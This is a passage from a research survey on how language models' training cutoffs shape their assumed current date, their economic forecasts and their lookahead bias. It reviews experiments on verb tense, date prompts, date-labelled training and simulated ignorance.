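The best forecasts past the cutoff come from a different kind of question, about the size of effects in economic studies. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models without web access the published plans of such studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked how large each effect would be. One question was how a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something. Vivalt then compared the models' answers with results first made public after each model's cutoff.

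GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that makes effects on different outcomes comparable. A benchmark that predicted the average effect from the other papers had a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The sample favours well-documented experiments whose results closely match the original plans, and these may be easier to forecast. Some results could also have entered the training data through talks or earlier drafts, although Vivalt searched for such cases and the models still beat the benchmark when she left out the papers they forecast most accurately.

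These questions probably depend less on the training era than a question about inflation does. An experiment compares people who receive a treatment with similar people who don't, at the same time and in the same economy. If a model underestimates current prices, its estimates for both groups may be too low by a similar amount, and much of the error disappears from the difference between them. The plan given to the model also describes who took part, what they received and how the researchers measured the result. The model mostly has to predict how people react to things like discounts or training courses, and those reactions may change slowly.

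Vivalt's figures give some support to this reading. On the same 21 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, with reliable knowledge up to May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, with a cutoff of January 2026, both had a mean squared error of 0.0226. Claude Fable 5, also with a January 2026 cutoff, was slightly worse at 0.0235. Only GPT-5.1 was clearly worse, at 0.0299. It has the oldest cutoff, September 2024, but it is also less capable, so the older cutoff may not be the reason. Eight months of extra knowledge apparently made little difference to forecasts of this kind. The training era could still matter for treatments whose results depend on current conditions, such as a cash payment during high inflation.

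### Changing only the training years

The cleanest way to test for an era effect is to hold the input constant and change the years in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for share returns in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*. They used small models that learn from series of numbers instead of text. For each design, they trained a separate model for every year, using returns up to the end of that year. They then gave the models identical histories of returns and asked for forecasts one to twelve months ahead.

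Changing the training years often changed the forecast substantially. With one design, replacing the correctly dated model with one whose training data ran a year later reversed the predicted direction of American share returns in 27.9% of months. The later models usually did worse, even though they had trained on the period they were forecasting. Among models trained on American returns, the later ones had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons. Results were more mixed for models trained on returns from around the world, and the later ones did slightly better in the typical American comparison.

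The experiment shows that two models given the same data can disagree because of how they were trained, as the formative explanation requires. It doesn't show that they lean towards their own eras, because Chen and colleagues measured the forecasts' accuracy, not whether a model trained through a crash expected lower returns than one trained through a boom. Because each model was trained from scratch, chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the changes. Unlike a language model, a model that sees only a column of returns can't learn from a date or a news report that conditions have changed.

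A model's training era could also shape its beliefs about cause and effect. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained in a period when currencies tended to gain value as inflation rose. The model might keep predicting that higher inflation will strengthen a currency, relying on memory instead of reasoning about the present. Supplying the current inflation rate wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is in how the model uses the figure. The paper uses the different training cutoffs of GPT-3.5 (September 2021) and GPT-4o (October 2023), but these models also differ greatly in ability.

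AI progress may be a good subject for a language-model version of the experiment, because the field changes so much in the sixteen months between the oldest and newest current cutoffs. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) collected models' forecasts of benchmark scores beyond April 2026. Nearly all the models predicted scores close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMMLU, a test of knowledge in many languages. These forecasts can't reveal much about an era effect, since no score can exceed 100%. The models disagreed far more about Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, particularly when the AI taking the test could use tools.

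That disagreement could come from the models' cutoffs, their general ability or uncertainty. A tester could give each model the same table of scores up to the present, ask it to predict the score a year later, and then repeat the question with the recent rate of improvement doubled or halved. If models with older cutoffs predicted slower progress from the same table than models of similar ability with newer cutoffs, missing data would no longer be a good explanation.

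## Whether stating the date changes what a model assumes

If a model gives an outdated answer because it assumes the wrong year, the simplest remedy is to tell it the date. Developers often do this in the system prompt, the instructions that software places before a conversation. But a model may repeat the date correctly and still answer as if it were some other year. In their experiments on the current year, van Adrichem and colleagues tested in detail how far a stated date affects a model's answers.

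### Measuring the year from verb tense

A model's associative current year is the year at which it switches from "was" to "is" or "will" when completing the prompt "In [year] there". Its declarative current year is the year it outputs when asked for the current year.

The researchers applied the associative measure to 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Its estimates differed from the developers' stated cutoffs by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. It gave the right year for four models, was one year off for seven and two years off for two. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 9 months. The Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same models, though it estimates the effective cutoff, not the stated one.

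An error of 10 months is only modest evidence that the measure works, because all 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, and answering "2023" every time would miss by only about 14 months. It is stronger evidence that the measure separated the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for models with a 2020 cutoff and years from 2021 to 2024 for those with a 2023 cutoff. Eight of the nine misses were too early, as expected if the last months before a cutoff have the least coverage.

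### Where the two years come from

OLMo 2 was pretrained first on a web collection and then on a curated one. From the first stage to the second, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one, and it stayed roughly the same through post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. Based on those counts alone, the present would be 2020 for the web collection and 2024 for the curated one, so the models' choice of tense seems to follow the training text quite closely.

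The year a model states as current settles only in post-training, and two retraining experiments help explain why. In one, the researchers removed every post-training example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. After retraining, the model's answers, which had varied by about fifteen years either way, agreed on 2021 instead of 2023. In the other, the researchers added a constant to the years in the examples. When they added 200, the model gave the current year as 2223. Practice in following instructions apparently makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples determine what the answer is.

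The researchers also altered the larger OLMo 2 model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for each word. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, then copied one component of the activations at the year from one run into the other. If that component carries the information about whether a year is past or future, the predicted verb should change to match the copied year. They found such a component in layers 4 to 22. Copying a random component gave the expected verb in only 14% of cases, the share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway.

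In another test, the researchers switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time. For verb tense, the parts that mattered most were at the year in early layers and at the last word in later ones. For direct questions about the current year, the important parts changed with the wording and were often at the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. The model seems to retrieve the tense for a year much as it retrieves a fact about a person. The researchers found no consistent route to the year it states as current, though another method might find one.

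### Attempts to update both years

If the two years depend on different parts of the model, changing one may not change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of changing the year in the smaller OLMo 2 model: stating the target year in a system prompt, tuning the model on examples with shifted years, and editing selected weights directly. Each cell in this table gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

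| Target | System prompt | Shifted examples | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
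| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The system prompt got the fullest test, with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of the model that had seen system prompts stating the year during tuning, the declarative year matched the target exactly in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. A version that had not seen such prompts during tuning gave the right declarative year in about half of the cases.

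The 1.7% exact-match rate makes the prompt look less useful than it probably is. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all of the roughly six exact matches must have come from the twelve target years in that range. The prompt therefore worked about half the time for years in which somebody might use the model. Some of those matches may have required little or no change, since the model already placed the present near 2023. Most of the failures were for years such as 1931 or 2190, and it isn't obvious that a user should want one line in a prompt to change the model's grammar that much.

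After tuning on shifted examples, the associative year matched the target in only one of eight cases, 2029. It was close to the target for 2041 and reached 2050 when the target was 2058. For all four targets before 2020, the associative year was 2020, so its closeness to the 2017 target may not reflect any movement towards it.

A weight edit aimed at verb tense brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the declarative year moved that year toward the targets but not the associative year.

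The researchers repeated the prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, did best. Its associative year (the one implied by its verb tense) matched the target in 53.3% of cases, and its declarative year (the one it stated) matched in all of them. Two smaller Qwen models also stated the right year every time, but their verb tense matched in only about 1% of cases. One Gemma model did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%), which is unexpected if the stated year is easier to change.

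Scores didn't rise steadily with model size, but they jumped from 1.1% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 53.3% for the next size up, so the strongest commercial models might score even higher. The scores also count only exact matches, so a model that switched tense one year too early got no credit.

### Does tense say anything about judgment?

A model could predict "was" after "In 2025 there" and still give sensible advice about mortgages in 2026. The table of word counts that the researchers built from the training text also has an associative current year, but it contains no beliefs about whether 5% is a high rate. Newspapers used "will" when they wrote about 2025 in advance, and a model that learned from them may reproduce the pattern without assuming anything about the present.

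Van Adrichem and colleagues ran two checks on whether the model's choice of tense is related to its factual knowledge, and both suggest it isn't. In one, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after OLMo 2's cutoff, but the model still preferred the past tense, as it did for every other event. Most text about a named event may describe it after it happened, in which case the preference reveals little about the model's sense of time.

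For the other check, they asked for the latest instance of 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the Summer Olympics or the British prime minister, and worded each question three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81% of the time and made something up in the rest. After the first stage of post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. So the same models could use verb tenses that placed the present within about a year of the cutoff, but name an officeholder from years before it.

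Stating a year can also change the facts a model gives, without any sign that it has changed the tense. As described earlier, adding "as of year 2022" to a prompt moved Llama 2's factual answers towards that year. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified small components that may make this possible. These components, which it calls temporal heads, help a model recall the version of a fact that belongs to a particular time. Switching them off made the models mix up time periods but left their knowledge of unchanging facts intact.

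A better reason to take the tense result seriously is that it shows how hard some habits from pretraining are to change. The link between years and verb tenses appears constantly in pretraining text, and one line in a prompt often can't override it. A model's idea of a normal mortgage rate might also persist despite a stated date, because it too comes from a huge number of unremarkable sentences. Or it might behave like a dated fact, which a model can recall fairly easily when given the year. The verb tense experiments can't show which is right, because they didn't test forecasts or judgments about what is normal.

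Evidence from forecasts is ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts hardly changed as the date in its prompt advanced, but the prompt contained no news about prices. Talkie's modern twin leaned towards modern answers even when the question specified the period, but much of that tendency was probably stylistic.

Weight editing could be a cleaner test. A researcher could move a model's associative year from 2023 to 2029 and ask for inflation forecasts before and after the edit, with the date and recent figures in both prompts. If the forecasts stayed the same, verb tense would have little to do with the model's economic judgments. If they changed, the researcher would still have to check that the edit hadn't damaged something else.

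### Putting dates into the training text

A date in a prompt has to work against pretraining text that mostly came without one. Researchers at Google tried the obvious alternative, which is to attach dates to the text itself. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, started from T5, an early Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They continued its training on news from 2010 to 2018 and put a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. Formally, the model learned

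P(y | x, t)

where x is the passage, y is the missing name or date and t is the year of publication. Ordinary training leaves out t. The model then sees one article in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and another in which he plays for the Lakers, with nothing to show that both were true at different times. Dhingra and colleagues call the result averaging, because the model ends up with low confidence in either answer.

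They compared the labelled model with one trained on the same text without labels and with a set of nine models, each trained on a single year of text. In the table, answers about facts that change, such as a footballer's club, are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for closer matches to the right answer. For news, the table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
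|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year labels | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

Date labels improved results slightly on every measure, and they corrected some errors about who held office in a given year. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the model without labels answered Theresa May, who was more prominent later in the training period, while the labelled model answered David Cameron. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without labels answered Janet Yellen and the labelled model answered Jerome Powell. Both models were trained on the same articles, so missing text can't explain the unlabelled model's errors.

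The single-year models' poor results on later news are also relevant to the comparison with cohorts. Dhingra and colleagues tested the 2018 model, which had the most recent training era of the nine, on text from 2019 and 2020. It did far worse than either model trained on all nine years. At least for predicting news, training on more text from a mixture of years worked better than training on less text from only the most recent year.

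None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The labels apparently helped with 2019 and 2020 by making the model more likely to repeat facts that hadn't changed. They also made it better at distinguishing which facts were likely to change. As the researchers moved the label from 2019 towards 2029, the labelled model lost confidence faster in facts that had changed during the training period than in facts that had stayed the same. A further 86 questions gave a similar result. With labels up to about 2022, the model became less certain about where a yearly event such as basketball's All-Star Game would take place, but stayed about as certain about the location of a landmark. With later labels, it became less certain about landmarks too.

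This seems to be the right response to learning that time has passed. The model keeps its best guess but becomes less sure of it, at a rate that depends on the subject. Year labels protect less against an anchored prior. A model could learn from them that 3% mortgage rates were typical of the 2010s, but for a year with no training text it would still have to extrapolate from years it has seen.

The label is also only a rough guide, because an article published in 2014 may discuss 1990 or 2020. Only 3.9% of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year from the training period, so the publication date was the best available clue for the rest. Labels made the model quicker to update. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the labelled model needed 10,000 further training steps to match a model trained from scratch for 300,000, and it forgot little about earlier years.

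Later work mostly varied where the date goes. TempoBERT, described in *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024), attaches a date to each text and sometimes hides it, so the model has to infer when the text was written. BiTimeBERT 2.0, the paper's own model, also uses the dates mentioned inside the text and puts special emphasis on people's names. *TiMoE* (2025) combines several expert models trained on different periods and switches off those trained on text from after the date in question. It answered about 3% more questions correctly than ordinary models of similar size on the paper's own test of dated facts. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds the elapsed time into the model through a separate channel instead of putting the date in the prompt. Zeroing or shuffling that input shows whether the model's choices depend on it.

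*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) points out that most of these methods require access to a model's training or internal workings, so people who use a commercial model can't apply them. It describes one method, ChroKnowPrompt, that needs only a prompt. The prompt gives the model correct facts from neighbouring years as examples, to steer it towards the right answer.

### What developers tell their models

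Developers currently rely mainly on the prompt to tell a model the date. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 gives both the model's cutoff, "the end of Jun 2026", and the current date, like the Opus 4.7 prompt described earlier. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes that the date appears only once, a few lines from the end. He thinks this makes sense for caching, which reuses the processing of the part of a prompt that stays the same. Anthropic put the date in the second sentence of the older Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt.

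Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check about events after its training cutoff. The prompt states that "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude says so", and that the model should then suggest a web search. This helps more with missing facts than with an outdated idea of a normal price, because a model may not realize that such an idea could be out of date.

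Anthropic has sometimes supplied individual facts as well as the date. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a cutoff of May 2026 and states that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, suspended access three days later because of export controls, and restored it on July 1. The prompt explains that this notice is the model's only source of information about these events.

An earlier prompt, for Claude Opus 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was the president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic says Opus 4.6 trained on data up to August 2025, so its training text should have covered more than six months of the new presidency. The model probably needed the reminder because the older, more heavily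 covered story about the 2020 election interfered with the newer fact, which is closer to an anchored prior than to a gap in knowledge. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

These prompts apply to Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic notes that they don't apply to its API, which other companies use to build the model into their software, so those companies have to supply the date themselves. Anthropic now states that even for the apps, the published prompts cover only some chats with web search turned off.

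Google has suggested that developers who use Gemini 3 Flash tell the model its cutoff and remind it that the year is 2025. A developer who never updated that reminder would now be giving the model the wrong year. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". The guide's example is a prompt claiming that crabs have never existed, but a model that strongly assumes it is 2024 might likewise disregard the true date.

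In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that the date was April 3, 2025. The model's reasoning treated this as most likely a typing error, and its reply cited an "internal system clock" that showed 2024. The model had no such clock, and other users explained that the version on Google's developer site could not check the date unless someone turned on a tool for it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports similar disbelief from Gemini 3 that November. These are anecdotes about older models, but they suggest that a date from a user may carry less weight than one in a system prompt, especially if post-training has trained the model to expect the date there.

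### What to assume when nobody gives the date

A model without a date can still make a better guess than its own cutoff. Suppose a developer releases a model 5 months after its cutoff, and people use it evenly for the next 12 months. The earliest questions arrive 5 months after the cutoff and the last ones after 17. The average is

release gap + (period of use / 2) = 5 + 12/2 = 11 months

If the model stays in use for two years instead, the average rises to 17 months.

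The same calculation gives rough figures for real models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out a little over four months after the end of that month. If people use it at a steady rate until its earliest possible retirement date, the average question will arrive about ten months after the cutoff. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google released Gemini 3 on November 18 of that year. If people used it at a steady rate for a year, the average question would arrive more than fifteen months after the cutoff.

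Use of a model is rarely even over time. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared about two months after its cutoff, and Fable 5.2 replaced it as Anthropic's leading model some ten weeks later. If nearly everybody switched at once, the average question to Fable 5.1 came only about three months after its cutoff. But some users may stay with an older model for a long time. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* describes that model as still available for people who prefer it, although Fable 5.2 was already out and Opus 4.7's cutoff was more than nine months old. A developer could measure the actual pattern of use and tell the model about it in post-training.

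A model's best guess of the current year can be later than the year its training data ends. If a model has a cutoff at the end of June 2026, is released five months later and is used evenly for a year, only one month of use falls in 2026. A given question then has an 11 in 12 chance of being asked in 2027, so the model should guess 2027, even though it has no training text from that year. Post-training on examples that are full of references to 2026 would probably teach it to answer 2026.

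A model may also have to estimate its own cutoff, and it will tend to guess too early because the last months before the cutoff have the least coverage. It should therefore start from a date somewhat later than the point where its knowledge seems to run out, then add the eleven months. Clues in the conversation can improve the guess. For example, a file dated March 2027 makes it very likely that the present is March 2027 or later. The user on Google's forum first noticed the problem because Gemini 2.5 blamed a 2025 date in a script's output on a fault in the computer's clock. If it had assumed that the present was about a year past its cutoff, the date would have looked ordinary.

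The elapsed time also matters for numbers. If the borrower in the earlier example gives no date, a model that expects to be eleven months past its cutoff has good reason to doubt that lenders still charge 3%. It can't tell from the passage of time whether rates have gone up or down, but it can give a wider range or ask the borrower what lenders are charging now.

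## Whether a prompt can give a model a different past

Developers tell a model the current date to bring it up to the present. Researchers often want a model to answer as if it were 2005 or 2021, so that they can check its forecasts against outcomes they already know. If the training era had only a superficial effect on a model, one line in a prompt could make it adopt the outlook of the earlier date and stop using what it had learned about later years.

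*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that training text often includes both the original news and later articles about how the market reacted. This makes it hard to stop a model from using later knowledge. For example, a model that learns about a company's loan also learns that the company's shares then jumped. If someone asks it to predict the effect of the loan, it can simply repeat that outcome. This is called lookahead bias, and it looks like forecasting skill.

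### Recall despite instructions

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o can recall economic data given only the name of a statistic and a date. For months before its October 2023 cutoff, its unemployment figures were off by 0.03 percentage points on average and its inflation figures by 0.04. After the cutoff, the errors were 0.26 and 0.38. Its daily figures for the S&P 500 share index were off by 0.6% before the cutoff and 17% after.

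The economists then told GPT-4o not to use information from after December 2010 and asked for American economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. The result depended on where they put the instruction. When it appeared only in the system prompt, the model answered for 50 of the 51 quarters after 2010, with an average error of 0.05 points. That was smaller than its error for the earlier quarters, which the instruction allowed it to recall. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters, and its average error on the other 13 rose to 0.59 points.

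Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the firmer instruction worked. The researcher wants to know what the same model would have forecast if its training had stopped in 2010, but no such model exists, so the researcher has only the full model's answers. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could come from real ignorance or a good imitation of it. They prove that, without further assumptions, no collection of these answers can reveal what the 2010 model would have forecast. The same is true after tuning a model to "forget", unless someone can check what changed inside it.

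Vintage models avoid this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve small vintage models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found that those whose training data covered the outcomes predicted share returns significantly better.

Later knowledge can also affect judgments that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify it as optimistic, while one that has also learned about the 2008 crash might classify it as negative. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it describes the kind of influence the formative explanation predicts.

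### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can remove the clues that would help a model recall the outcome, instead of telling it to ignore what it knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements of companies' investor calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the exact quarter from a statement about shipping delays, order backlogs and a large contract.

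Masking worked better for smaller companies and for short texts. The model identified smaller companies in 31% of calls. Given a single headline about one of the largest companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines.

Identifying a company doesn't prove that the model remembers the text. When GPT-4o was given a month of masked headlines about one company, it identified the company 21% of the time if the headlines were from before its cutoff and 29% if they were from after it. The second figure comes from only 133 cases, but it suggests that the model often works out the company from the kind of business described. But if the headlines predate the cutoff, identifying the company is enough to let the model use whatever it remembers about the company's later results.

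### The same figures in 2005 and 2030

*Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev, describes a way to detect leaked knowledge without knowing what an ignorant model would have forecast. The test uses two prompts that differ only in their dates. Both tell the model to use no knowledge of the world from after May 15, 2002, except for three figures: the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, the American economy has grown by 3.6% in a year, and prices have risen by 3.5%. One prompt gives the current date as May 15, 2005, when these figures were correct. The other gives it as February 15, 2030, and still presents the figures as the latest data. Both ask for the interest rate a year later.

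If a model used nothing from after 2002, its forecasts for 2006 and 2031 should have the same distribution over many attempts, because it would have no basis for treating the two dates differently.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open models from Chinese companies. They used figures from 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 and set the pretend cutoff three years before each real date. They collected 100 forecasts from each prompt. No model passed the test for interest rates, inflation or growth. All three answer without a long reasoning stage, so the result may not apply to models that have one.

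The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts for all three. When it gave 2030, they treated inflation as the greater danger. The figures for May 2021 were similar, but the real date led to higher growth forecasts because the models treated the economy as recovering from the pandemic.

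The models' explanations often didn't reveal the leak. DeepSeek-V3.1 could justify a gloomy forecast for 2008 without mentioning any events from that year. In one example, Kimi-K2 reasoned from the interest rate rises of the 1990s to a forecast of 5% for May 2006, the exact rate the Federal Reserve had set by then. The reasoning is sensible, so readers can't tell from the explanation alone whether the model remembered the answer.

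A model's forecasts might also depend on the date itself, perhaps because 2030 appears often in science fiction. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the pretend cutoff at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but the model still failed the test when both dates were in the same month.

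Identical figures led to different forecasts when the stated date changed, so a date can affect a model's judgment about the economy. The experiments on verb tense didn't show whether this could happen. The date seems to have prompted the model to use what it knew about that period. Much of the leaked knowledge was about the circumstances of the time, such as a banking crisis. Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to anything after the forecast date in the responses they read, though later knowledge could have affected the numbers without appearing in the text.

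### Forgetting a fact and forgetting its consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested how well a pretend cutoff works for different kinds of knowledge. The success rates are averages for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1:

| What the model must set aside | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | With a 2022 cutoff, the American president is Joe Biden | 82.5% |
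| A newer meaning of a word | With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| The consequences of an event | With a 2018 cutoff, the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is difficult because it doesn't mention the pandemic, which delayed the Games until 2021. The model has to recognize that its answer depends on an event it is supposed to know nothing about. The 70% success rate for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because a definition counted as a success if it moved at all towards the older meaning. Random variation alone might produce a success about half the time.

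Reasoning models did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of those questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* improved the results by having models write a short passage before answering. In self-recall, the model states its pretend cutoff, and in question-recall, it lists relevant facts from before that cutoff, with their years. Using both methods raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers about consequences from 50.5% to 66.4%, and Llama 3.3's from 39.0% to 58.6%. The starting scores are higher than Gao and colleagues' 19.2% partly because the later study selected and scored the questions differently. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its score to 25.1%, possibly because this led it to bring up the later events.

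The follow-up also tested Llama 3.3 on whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with a pretend cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The two recall steps together raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" more often would also have raised the rate.

These gains show that models can get better at answering as if they didn't know something. Forecasts are a stricter test, because leaked knowledge can improve their accuracy without appearing in any answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. About 200 questions had been settled before any of the models' real cutoffs, and 276 were settled after all of them. The instruction closed 48%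 of the accuracy gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, where the outcomes probably received far more coverage.

The newer questions may simply have been harder, particularly for a model that was actually forecasting from January 2023. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models on questions resolved in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but the pattern is hard to explain without leaked knowledge.

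Reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though almost 99% of their written reasoning didn't refer to later events. The tests probably measure different abilities, which would explain why these models still succeeded on the Olympics type of question. Reasoning can help a model work out what someone in 2018 would have expected, but it doesn't stop a remembered outcome from influencing the probability it gives.

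### Two economists in one model

Changing a model's outlook could be easier than removing its knowledge, since its training text already contains many outlooks. Stevanović tested this with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o by asking them to play an economist and forecast US inflation for each month of 2021. The "experienced" economist had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the 1973 oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. The "young" economist had started in the mid-2000s and knew the 1970s only from textbooks. A neutral prompt described no past.

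Each prompt came with the economic data available in January, April, July or October 2021. Stevanović ran every combination of economist and date five times on each model, for a total of 120 runs. The averages for three of the dates were:

| Data date | Experienced | Young | Gap in the 2021 average | Months left to forecast | Gap per month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points | 12 | 1.45 points |
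| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points | 9 | 2.27 points |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points | 3 | 1.52 points |

The last column is calculated from the published averages, assuming both economists used the same official figures for months already in the data. Actual inflation averaged 6.93%. The gap in the yearly average was about as large as the gap between older and younger Americans in surveys that year.

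The two roles also led to different interpretations of the same data in the models' descriptions of their methods. In the experienced role, 25% growth in the money supply was a strong sign of inflation, while in the young role it was noise, because money growth hadn't predicted inflation after 2008. These descriptions may not show how the models produced their numbers, but the difference looks more like a change of prior than a missing fact.

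Both models' training data included what happened in 2021, and the instruction to know nothing about it can't be trusted. Stevanović's solution is to study the gap instead of the forecasts. He assumes that leaked knowledge shifts both forecasts by the same amount, in which case it cancels out:

(experienced + leak) − (young + leak) = experienced − young

This would work even if the leak were large, but the assumption may be wrong. The experienced economist's prompt mentions the oil embargo and the inflation of the 1970s, which also appear in many articles about 2021, so this prompt could bring up more knowledge of the outcome than the young economist's and make the gap too wide. Leaked knowledge could also narrow the gap by pulling both forecasts towards the true figure. Suppose the forecasts would otherwise be 4% and 2%, and the model gives a quarter of the weight to a remembered figure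 of 7%. The forecasts become 4.75% and 3.25%, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5.

A related objection is that mentioning the 1970s might only prime the model to give higher numbers, without changing how it weighs history. Stevanović replies that the young economist's prompt also contains suggestive terms, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and that the neutral forecasts fell between the other two at every date. But the neutral forecasts would also fall in between if one prompt primed high numbers and the other primed low ones. The young economist's prompt describes a view of inflation "anchored to the low-and-stable dynamics of the past two decades", which is close to an instruction to forecast low inflation.

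His other reply is that the gap narrowed as new data arrived, whereas a fixed priming effect would have stayed the same. But much of the narrowing comes from averaging over the whole year. By October, nine of the twelve months were already in the data, so they were the same for both economists. For the remaining three months, the experienced economist forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The average gap was about 1.5 points, narrower than in April but slightly wider than in January. The new data may have had some effect, but the results don't show the two economists converging over the year.

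*Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes research by Zarifhonarvar in which giving a model a political orientation changed its inflation forecasts, producing partisan differences like those in human surveys. The model may therefore be reproducing what a certain kind of person tends to say, whether or not that person's experience is the reason. A cleaner version of Stevanović's experiment would state only the year the economist started work. If the gap remained without any mention of oil, stagflation or low inflation, those words would be less likely to have caused it.

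### Role-play and the comparison with cohorts

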